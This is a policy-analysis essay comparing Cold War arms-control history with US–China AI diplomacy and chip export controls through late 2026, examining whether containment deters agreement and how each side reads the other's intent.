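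A day earlier, the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the commander-in-chief of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and blocking each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, to signal what they were about to do and not to practise attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies were to meet every year to go over complaints. The agreement didn't need inspectors because captains could see for themselves whether a ship was bearing down on them.

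The summit went ahead although Nixon had ordered the mining of Haiphong, the main port of the Soviet Union's ally North Vietnam, two weeks earlier, while Soviet ships were in the harbour. This is an even starker case than the Shenzhen meeting, which took place three days after the new chip rule. In both cases, leaders had good reason to cancel but decided that the meeting mattered more to them.

The year 1972 is nevertheless a poor example of agreement under tight containment. The United States had been loosening its export controls since the Export Administration Act of 1969. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* describes this as a retreat from an almost total trade embargo. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, favoured linkage, and Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023) observe that the idea runs through a published collection of documents from the period.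 Moscow therefore had some reason to expect that good behaviour on missiles would bring trade.

The same link failed after Congress, in late 1974, made normal trade terms depend on whether the Soviet Union let people emigrate, above all Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975 but kept negotiating about missiles. If it had been accepting missile limits mainly to get trade, it should have lost interest in them then, so it evidently also wanted them for their own sake.

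### Did rivals return cooperation?

Single episodes can be interpreted in different ways, so it helps to look at everything the rivals did over a longer period. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* does this for relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. It uses *events data*, which researchers create by scoring reports of government actions on a scale from hostile to cooperative. For example, a threat gets a low score and a trade deal a high one.

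They then used time-series statistics to test whether one country's behaviour helped to predict how another would later treat it, after controlling for the second country's own recent conduct. The control matters because governments tend to keep behaving as they did before. If Washington was friendly to Moscow in May, it may simply have been friendly in April as well, whatever Moscow had done in between. Reciprocity means that Washington became friendlier after a friendly move by Moscow than its own past behaviour would predict.

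Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They conclude that relations improved in the later decades, though setbacks undid part of the progress. Habit still explained much of what the three governments did. The links between them were uneven, and relations between two of them could affect how each treated the third.

This supports the idea behind GRIT, that a cooperative move tends to bring one in return. But because hostile and friendly acts are on the same scale, reciprocity also means returning hostility, so the finding equally suggests that new sanctions may bring hostility in return. It also concerns the general tone of relations, which can become friendlier without an agreement, and a government can't use an average over four decades to predict whether its next concession will be returned. Some of the pattern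 may also come from events that pushed all the governments the same way, as the Cuban crisis did.

### When agreement failed

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. The treaty was already in trouble in the US Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In the first week of January 1980, Carter stopped sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, which it never approved.

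The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan led to both tighter containment and the failure of SALT II. Someone who looked only at the export controls and the treaty would wrongly conclude that the controls had caused the treaty to fail. Similarly, a dispute over Taiwan might lead to both new chip controls and a cancelled meeting on AI, and it would be easy to blame the controls for the cancellation. Both governments still said they would respect SALT II's limits, and they largely did so until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Judged by the signs of willingness used for AI agreements, SALT II is a mixed case, because the two states signed it and mostly complied with it but never brought it into force.

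US-Soviet relations got worse in 1983. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March, and in September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. NATO had decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20s aimed at the region. On 23 November, as the first American missiles arrived in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on these weapons. The talks on long-range missiles lapsed a few weeks later.

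Yet the two governments kept negotiating about the hotline after their missile talks broke down. According to FAS, negotiators met in Moscow in August 1983, before the walk-out, and again in January, April and July 1984. On 17 July they agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could send each other maps and charts. This is good evidence that rivalry does more harm to demanding agreements than to modest ones, since the same two governments were dealing with both subjects at the same time.

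The Biological Weapons Convention failed in a worse way. Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a Soviet promise. The convention banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian agency that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

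The Soviet cheating began during détente, when relations were at their best and the embargo was loosening, so a state that feels less threatened may still cheat. Kennedy had said in his speech that hostile nations can be relied on to keep treaties that serve their own interests, and no others. Soviet leaders evidently decided that a secret arsenal served their interests better, and the convention had no provision that was likely to expose it. This is a reason to be cautious about any AI promise that a state could break inside an ordinary-looking laboratory.

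### The road back to a treaty

The missile talks resumed in March 1985, the same week that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. That summer he halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States refused, but he kept the halt in place for about a year and a half. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Ronald Reagan came close to a sweeping agreement but could not agree on Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Gorbachev had made any deal on other missiles depend on limits to that plan, but he dropped the condition in February 1987.

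The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with the Soviet Union giving up more than twice as many as the United States. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

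The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the strongest case for supporters of pressure. Four years after NATO began deploying its missiles in Europe, Moscow accepted Reagan's 1981 proposal that neither side have any such missiles. But the immediate effect of the deployment was that Moscow walked out of the talks. By the time it agreed, the Soviet Union also had a new leader and a weakening economy, and inspection methods had improved. We therefore can't tell how much the pressure contributed.

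The pressure that may have worked came from American missiles of the same sort that the INF Treaty banned, so Washington could offer to remove them in exchange for the Soviet ones. It did not offer to end the technology embargo, but the Soviet Union still signed the treaty in 1987. That same year, Congress was outraged that a Toshiba subsidiary had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

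### Lists exchanged between enemies

India and Pakistan are an example from outside the Cold War. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to tell each other every year where these are. The agreement took effect in January 1991. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, says that each side gave its list to the other's diplomats on 1 January 2026, as it has every year since 1992.

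That was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The run spans the Kargil war of 1999 and the long military standoff of 2001–02. The latest came less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan in what it called Operation Sindoor (NE Herald, 2026).

The practice is impressive, but it requires little of either government. Each writes its own list, and nobody inspects anything. In 1992 each reportedly left out a uranium enrichment plant. The lists are secret, so outsiders can confirm that the diplomats met but not that the lists are accurate. Neither country is known to have hit a listed site in 2025, but both had good reason to avoid doing so even without an agreement, because wind could carry radiation across their shared border.

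In April 2025, India suspended its part in another agreement with Pakistan, the Indus Waters Treaty, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir that it blamed on Pakistan. The treaty had survived several wars since 1960. India could use it to punish Pakistan, which depends on the rivers, whereas withholding its own list would have gained India nothing and lost it Pakistan's. Agreements that both sides need equally may be less likely to be suspended over other disputes than more valuable ones that one side needs more.

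### What the successes share, and what they hide

Most of the agreements that lasted dealt with a danger that both sides could picture, such as fallout, a collision between warships or a war that nobody had ordered. They also let the main contest continue. The hotline did not require either country to give up a weapon, the test ban allowed testing underground, and the 1972 freeze allowed more warheads.

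Several agreements between hostile states became possible only when negotiators stopped insisting on a larger demand. The hotline had to be separated from plans for general disarmament, the test ban had to leave out underground tests, and the INF Treaty had to be separated from missile defence. This pattern is evidence against linking issues as a way to reach agreements, though a negotiator could reply that the larger demand gave him something to concede.

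These lessons are biased because they come mostly from successes. Writers on cooperation between enemies usually cite the hotline, but few mention the two sides' 1958 conference on surprise attack, which also addressed a shared danger and which FAS says ended without conclusive results. If most of the failures also involved a shared danger, finding one in every success is weak evidence that shared danger leads to agreement. The same problem applies to containment, because the embargo was in force for every Soviet refusal after 1950 as well as every Soviet signature. A fair test would need a list of all the proposals either side made, including those that failed, and a measure of how tight the embargo was each time.

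Success is also hard to judge. FAS says the hotline has proved valuable, and cites 1967, when Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli war to explain the American fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. That was surely useful, but we can't know whether Moscow would otherwise have misread those movements.

### Missiles are not models

The Cold War embargo, CoCom, restricted computers and machine tools, while the arms treaties covered tests, launchers and missiles, so Washington could deny the Soviet Union a computer without affecting what the two sides were negotiating about. Chip controls restrict computing power, which a verified limit on AI would probably also cap. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a cap as another form of chip control. But the overlap also makes a trade like the INF Treaty possible, because easing the controls could be one side of the bargain.

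The American and Chinese economies are also much more closely linked than the American and Soviet economies were. The Jamestown Foundation points out that the CoCom embargo was easier to enforce because Stalin had already cut his bloc off from Western trade. Chinese developers buy or rent American chips, so a change in the export rules can upset their plans within weeks. These rules keep changing, whereas CoCom was a permanent nuisance that the Soviet Union could live with.

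During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and knew roughly how many they had, but private companies build most of the strongest AI models. These models can also improve a great deal in the time it takes diplomats to agree on an agenda, and SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. No AI accident has yet frightened Washington and Beijing as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow. If that fear was the real cause of the 1963 agreements, the most important motive for an AI agreement is missing.

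The hotline is the closest model for the new incident channel, and its history makes the channel's unclear thresholds somewhat less worrying. In 1962 the United States argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line. The hotline agreement did specify details such as the cable's route, the equipment, who paid for what, and each government's duty to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly. No comparable details are public for the AI channel. An annex could supply them, but a government whose AI system has escaped may still not know what the system is doing, or even that it has escaped. In 1967, by contrast, Washington knew what its own fleet was doing and only had to say so.

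## How do Washington and Beijing read each other's intent?

Chinese leaders accuse the United States of trying to hold their country down, and many American officials suspect that China would use talks or an agreement to catch up. Accusations are easy to make, so what each government has refused to do is better evidence of whether these beliefs matter.

### Xi's charge of containment

In March 2023, Xi Jinping told delegates at an annual political meeting in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, according to state media, as quoted by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2023). McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, called the remark striking because Xi's public comments are usually bland. State Department spokesman Ned Price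 denied that Washington wanted to contain, suppress or hold back China.

The chip controls were then five months old. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) recounts that the US Commerce Secretary said they were aimed at China's military capacity, and that the Treasury Secretary later said they were not designed to stifle China's modernisation. But three weeks before the controls came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Taken literally, his statement was enough for Chinese officials to conclude that the aim was to hold China back.

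Xi repeated the charge to Biden in a phone call in April 2024, saying that China would not sit back and watch if the United States insisted on containing China's high-tech development. Beijing still held talks on AI with Washington in Geneva the following month.

By July 2026, Xi's language was milder. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). DW (2026) pointed out that he did not name the United States. In the same part of the speech, he said AI must always remain under human control.

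The change may reflect Xi's audience more than his beliefs. In 2023 he was speaking to Chinese delegates, and in 2026 to foreign leaders whom he wanted to join a new Chinese-backed organisation for AI cooperation. State-linked media still used the word "containment" that summer.

American officials could also point to Xi's own record in response to the complaint about overstretching. In October 2022, he gave national security its own section in his report to the Communist Party congress for the first time and called it "the bedrock of national rejuvenation", according to China Leadership Monitor.

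### AI safety as another restriction

Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, often signals official thinking. In late August 2026 it said Washington must prove American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" talks could begin. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post described American proposals for "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

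Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, traces this fear to Washington's earlier use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls. A safety rule could also put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and they can't recall a model once people have copied it. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model might be sensible, but it would burden these companies more than American rivals that keep their models on their own servers.

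According to Bloomberg's report, Chinese officials also had a more direct worry that someone could use Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, as a weapon against China. They questioned why Anthropic denied China access to it for normal purposes.

The first AI dialogue went ahead in September without any public sign that Washington had met Yuyuantantian's condition. Either the condition was a bargaining position, or Beijing did not consider the meeting "substantive".

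### Why Beijing dismissed calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he wrote would require cooperation with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. According to the same article, he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

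The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, complained more generally of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explained that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's computing power.

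The Global Times was right that Amodei's chip proposals amounted to containment. But its editorial, as quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, made the much stronger claim that curbing China was the "true agenda" of Amodei's essay. A slowdown would also have constrained Amodei's own company, but this is only weak evidence of his sincerity, since the side that is ahead loses less from a slowdown that preserves its lead.

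China also had reasons unrelated to containment to reject a slowdown. Mint reports that the Chinese government sees AI as a way to increase economic growth and national power, and that Chinese AI executives have generally not called for slower development.

China rejected a slowdown but still recognized the danger. Its internet regulator had updated its AI safety framework to stress monitoring for AI escaping human control. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release over the past year, so publishing them was not yet normal practice, despite the growing research interest.

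The US government had also made no offer for Beijing to refuse. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" and suggested that people who made them might be helping China. The Global Times had a similar suspicion about slowing down, which it thought would serve the United States.

### Tsinghua's case for limited cooperation

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that people in China widely see a "strategic intent to contain China's development" behind American talk of security. Each government therefore asks first whether a proposal would help the other side, even when both accept that the danger it addresses is real.

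Xiao also argues that Western governments expect rules and openness to build trust gradually, while China tends to want trust before it cooperates. This would explain China's reluctance to accept inspections. The argument also suits Beijing, since it implies that Washington must change its behaviour first. It can't be true of every kind of agreement, because China accepted the dialogue and the incident channel while distrust was high. Xiao proposes limited arrangements like these because they don't require the two countries to trust each other.

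Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the idea of a race leads officials to see even precautions as attacks, much as in Jervis's spiral model. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes several examples from the summer of 2026. Washington restricted Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds and considered extra reviews of Chinese AI models. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

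This September article advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The Trump administration imposed such measures before the Shenzhen meeting and still reached an understanding, but restraint might be necessary for a more demanding agreement.

Tsinghua's scholars are not independent of the Chinese state, and their English-language articles are partly meant to persuade foreigners. But Xiao also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted from the talks, which pure propaganda would have left out. Concern about AI risk is acceptable in official Chinese media too. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, discussed AI's dangers with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in July 2026, according to the newsletter Pekingnology.

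In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) asks Washington not to view every part of AI governance in terms of "technological containment or ideological competition", advice that would also be useful to Beijing.

### What Washington suspects

Washington suspects that China would use contact between experts to acquire American technology. It also suspects that China would use negotiations or a pause to gain time. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued, China could catch up. China could also use the time to build its own chip industry.

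Disputes over past promises have added to these suspicions. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks. Xi also said that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands. US officials later accused China of breaking the cyber agreement, and by 2018 China had reportedly placed missiles on some of the islands.

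These beliefs do affect which cooperation the United States refuses. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA, the US space agency, from working directly with China unless it gets special permission. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, but suspicion led them to limit it to basic research and exclude critical and emerging technologies.

Smuggling gives American officials a further reason for suspicion. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. Such cases show that buyers evade the controls, but not that the Chinese government organised the smuggling or would break an AI agreement. A government may refuse to enforce a rival's export rules and still keep its own promises.

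The dispute over copying American models concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of leading American models, the Los Angeles Times reported. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. It added that many AI companies use distillation, which defends the practice more than it denies the accusation. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies learned a great deal just by questioning the models, and American officials have reason to worry about what those companies could learn from joint safety tests.

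Many Americans also fear that restraint would hand China the lead. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that "if we slow down, China won't" one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries' AI. Nobody has tested this belief, because the United States has not slowed down and given China a chance to follow.

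Each side also reads the other's willingness to talk as weakness. When the governments announced their dialogue in May 2026, Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing its lead. A government that thinks its rival needs a deal more than it does may wait for a better offer.

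### How far do Americans agree about China?

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) doubt the common claim that Americans of all kinds now agree about the Chinese threat. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts were academics, think tank researchers and senior policymakers from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations. On a scale from 0 to 6, respondents rated the threat to US interests from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad.

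Policymakers felt more threatened than each of the other groups, by 0.82 to 1.07 points. Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. East Asia specialists were less worried than other experts, and security specialists were more worried. The gap between policymakers and the public is a reason to be cautious, at least on this subject, about Kertzer's finding that researchers exaggerate such differences.

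Lin and Ralston also tested the effect of reassurance by having some randomly chosen respondents first read one of three defences of the programme, attributed to China's foreign minister.

| China's message | Change in perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts | 0.50 points lower among think tank researchers |
| The programme can benefit everyone, including the United States | about 0.53 points lower among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
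| The United States also invests in Africa, so criticising China is a double standard | about 0.23 points higher among policymakers and the public |

None of the messages seemed to reassure policymakers as a group, and the one about fairness made them more suspicious. That is awkward for Beijing, which often complains of double standards. Yuyuantantian's demand for equal rules and the Commerce Ministry's protest before the December 2026 summit both appealed to fairness. Chinese officials may think they are asking for equal treatment while their American counterparts hear a challenge to US leadership.

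The survey was about infrastructure, and respondents read about debt relief rather than watching China provide it. Lin and Ralston also compared many subgroups, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results still show that American opinion varied, and that the people with the most influence on policy were the hardest to reassure.

### How suspicion spread from the army to the economy

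Kot's Oxford thesis explains how an American worry about China's army turned into controls on the whole country. Vaynman and Volpe asked how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Kot argues that this also depends on the country that has the technology, because the uses are harder to tell apart where the state can direct private companies and where the army buys much of its equipment from civilian industry.

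From the 1990s, the United States tried to sell to Chinese civilians but not to the army. Under a 1996 rule, for example, American companies could sell computers to China without a licence up to a limit on computing power, which was more than three times as high for civilian customers as for military ones. This policy made sense only if officials could tell the two kinds of customer apart, and reforms that gave Chinese companies more independence encouraged the belief that this was possible.

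That belief weakened under Xi. In 2016 his government made *military–civil fusion* a national strategy. This policy uses civilian companies and technology to strengthen the armed forces. Washington responded by adding companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities listed for supporting the military rose from 132 to 712. By October 2022 US officials had concluded that restricting individual companies was not enough, and they introduced the country-wide chip controls.

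It is hard to say how closely Chinese companies are tied to the military. According to official figures, under 3.5% of relevant civilian firms took part in military development and production in 2016. But one study looked at AI contracts the Chinese military published in 2020 and found that about 61% of the known suppliers were private technology companies. The US Defense Department has also had to take two companies, Xiaomi and Hesai, off a list of military companies after they challenged their listing in court.

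Kot presents the thesis as a single case study with limited reach. The history in it suggests that ambiguity about whether Chinese customers were civilian or military does not fully explain the controls. In the 1980s the United States knowingly helped China's army because both countries opposed the Soviet Union. The distinction between civilian and military customers became important only after relations soured in 1989. Fear of China's intentions made the ambiguity dangerous, and Xi's policies then increased it.

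China can apply the same reasoning to the United States, whose armed forces also buy from private technology companies. A Chinese official who sees Mythos as a possible weapon is treating an American company much as Washington treats Chinese ones.

### When China breaks off talks

Talks on other shared dangers are a better test of Beijing's motives than its speeches, because China has broken off several such talks. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) responded on 5 August with eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.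 *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (Wang, 2022) reports that when Washington suggested Beijing had overreacted, the ministry insisted that the measures were justified.

In July 2024, China halted talks on nuclear arms control and blamed continued US arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023.

| Talks | Halted | Resumed |
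|---|---|---|
| Climate | August 2022 | Xi and Biden agreed to resume in November 2022 |
| Defence policy | August 2022 | agreed in November 2023, held in January 2024 |
| Military safety at sea | August 2022 | agreed in November 2023, held in April 2024 |
| Regional military commanders | August 2022 | agreed in November 2023, held in September 2024 |
| Nuclear arms control | July 2024 | not by the time Biden left office in January 2025 |

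The timing suggests that these suspensions were not a response to containment through chip controls. China agreed to resume climate talks about five weeks after the first controls of October 2022, and military talks about four weeks after Washington tightened the controls in October 2023. It responded to the controls with trade measures instead, such as its 2023 restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

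Taiwan explains the timing much better. China also broke off military exchanges in January 2010 over an American arms sale to Taiwan, more than a decade before the chip controls. But Chinese leaders may not separate Taiwan from containment. Shi Yinhong, an international relations specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, told McDonald that the leadership saw containment "in all respects, especially in strategic and military fields". He listed both weapons sales to Taiwan and new export blacklistings as acts that China regarded as hostile.

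The suspensions also show signs of bargaining. China cancelled mostly activities that Washington valued and left trade off the list. When Beijing agreed to resume cooperation on drugs in November 2023, the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List. China also refused a meeting of defence ministers in June 2023 while its minister, Li Shangfu, was under US sanctions. He lost his post that October, which removed one obstacle to military talks. These cases suggest that American restrictions can affect how long a suspension lasts, even when a dispute over Taiwan caused it.

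Beijing may have given up little by halting the nuclear talks. Two months before the halt, US officials had complained that China had declined a second meeting and had not properly answered their proposals, so Beijing may have used Taiwan as a reason to end talks it didn't want. Four months after the halt, Xi agreed with Biden that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that declaration didn't require the limits or disclosure that the talks might have led to.

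China cancelled its meetings with the United States on safety at sea over a politician's visit, even though their purpose, like that of the incident channel, was to prevent accidents. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their naval agreement two weeks after the mining of Haiphong. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Beijing might therefore stop using an AI channel during a dispute over Taiwan, when a misread AI failure would be most dangerous.

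### Why public statements are poor evidence of belief

Chinese officials publicly insist that their country has no interest in importing American chips, but analysts privately admit that Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without them, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. The officials' claim makes China seem less vulnerable to pressure, so Beijing would have reason to repeat it even if it were false.

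According to the same article, Chinese experts used to stress ideological hostility when explaining American policy, but some now see China as collateral damage in an American argument over big technology companies. They expect that if US politicians slow American AI developers, those politicians will also slow Chinese firms to avoid being accused of handing China a victory. These experts believe American restrictions would hurt China but don't think that is their main purpose, a distinction that rarely appears in official statements.

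American statements can be just as self-interested. Companies that want government support or light regulation benefit from talk of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a message in which Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang may well have believed it, but the slogan would also have been good for his business.

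State-linked accounts are especially hard to interpret. A post on Yuyuantantian may express the leadership's view, test Washington's reaction or stir up patriotism at home, and Beijing can disown it later. Scholars in China also must be careful about contradicting the leadership, so their agreement that the United States is pursuing containment is not independent confirmation.

Statements that hurt the speaker's own case, such as the private admissions about chips, are more reliable evidence. So are actions that require a government to give something up. An American arms sale to Taiwan would be a good test. If Beijing cancelled other meetings but kept answering messages on the incident channel, it would be giving up a familiar form of leverage because it thought the danger from AI was real.

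## What happened to US–China AI talks as chip controls changed?

This table uses four years of dated events to show what happened to AI talks when pressure rose or fell. Most of the pressure is American, though China applies some too. Nobody can yet tell whether Beijing would keep answering the incident channel during a dispute over Taiwan, because there is no public sign that the channel works.

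| Date | Pressure or relief | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Pressure: first US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | none |
| October 2023 | Pressure: US tightens the controls | none |
| November 2023, California | no change | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | Pressure: US cancels some licences to sell to Huawei and raises tariffs on Chinese chips | Geneva talks |
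| November 2024, Lima | no change | Biden and Xi agree that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | Pressure: US restricts AI memory chips and more tools, then limits chip sales worldwide; China bans exports of three minerals to the US | none |
| April 2025 | Pressure: US requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | none |
| May – August 2025 | Relief: US abandons the worldwide limits and allows H20 sales | none |
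| September – October 2025 | Pressure: US extends its export blacklist to subsidiaries; China widens rare-earth controls | none |
| 30 October 2025, Busan | Relief: both sides suspend those measures for a year | Xi names AI as a possible area of cooperation |
| December 2025 | Relief: Trump says Nvidia may sell China its stronger H200 chip | none |
| May 2026, Beijing | Mixed: reports of H200 approvals, new US sanctions on Chinese firms | Trump and Xi agree to start AI talks |
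| September 2026, Washington | Relief: the two sides extend their trade truce to 10 January 2027 | First AI dialogue; agreement on further dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 October 2026 | Pressure: China proposes limits on exports of 23 AI technologies | none |
| 16 November 2026 | Pressure: US restricts remote access to chips | none |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | The remote-access rule takes effect | Spoken understanding on military AI |
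| 30 November 2026 | Pressure: China restricts robot exports; US warns companies about doing business in China | none |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the first chip controls and announced nothing on AI. Washington tightened the controls a year later, on 17 October 2023, and on 15 November the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI.

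Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese delegation attended even though the US government had cancelled some companies' licences to sell chips to Huawei a week earlier, and Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors, the same day.

The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Beijing said its officials had taken a stern position on American restrictions and suppression in AI.

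Both governments later talked about holding a second round, but none took place under Biden. This fits the claim that containment deters agreement, but the evidence would be stronger if Beijing had cited the chip controls as its reason, as it cited arms sales to Taiwan when it halted the nuclear talks that July.

The Geneva talks may still have helped the two countries reach a shared position on human control of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to promise, as the United States, Britain and France had, that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over those decisions. Both governments included the affirmation in their written accounts of the meeting.

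The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an officer could comply with it while relying on a machine to determine whether an attack was under way. Neither country had announced any plan to let a computer launch its missiles, so the promise required little change from them.

Sixteen days after the nuclear statement, Washington restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need, along with more kinds of chipmaking tools, and added 140 entities to its export blacklist. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The statement had not won China any relief from export controls, but it did not cause the new ones either, since Biden's officials had been preparing them for months.

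### Eighteen months without talks

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

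Trump's policy towards China changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. By August it was granting licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so some of this relief had little value to the Chinese government. The same may be true of the H200. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chips, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

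The United States eased its controls the most after China made its largest threat. On 9 October 2025, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, where China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. By China's account, Xi named AI as one of several areas with good prospects for cooperation. The two sides made no specific agreement on AI.

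Official AI talks returned only with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks but had announced few details by July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Relief from chip controls had therefore lasted a year before the two governments made any progress on AI.

The visit also came at a tense time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists US sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries, and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, among the events surrounding it. Bessent told CNBC that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He is probably right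 about the US side, but his remark does not establish whether China agreed to talk because it was behind.

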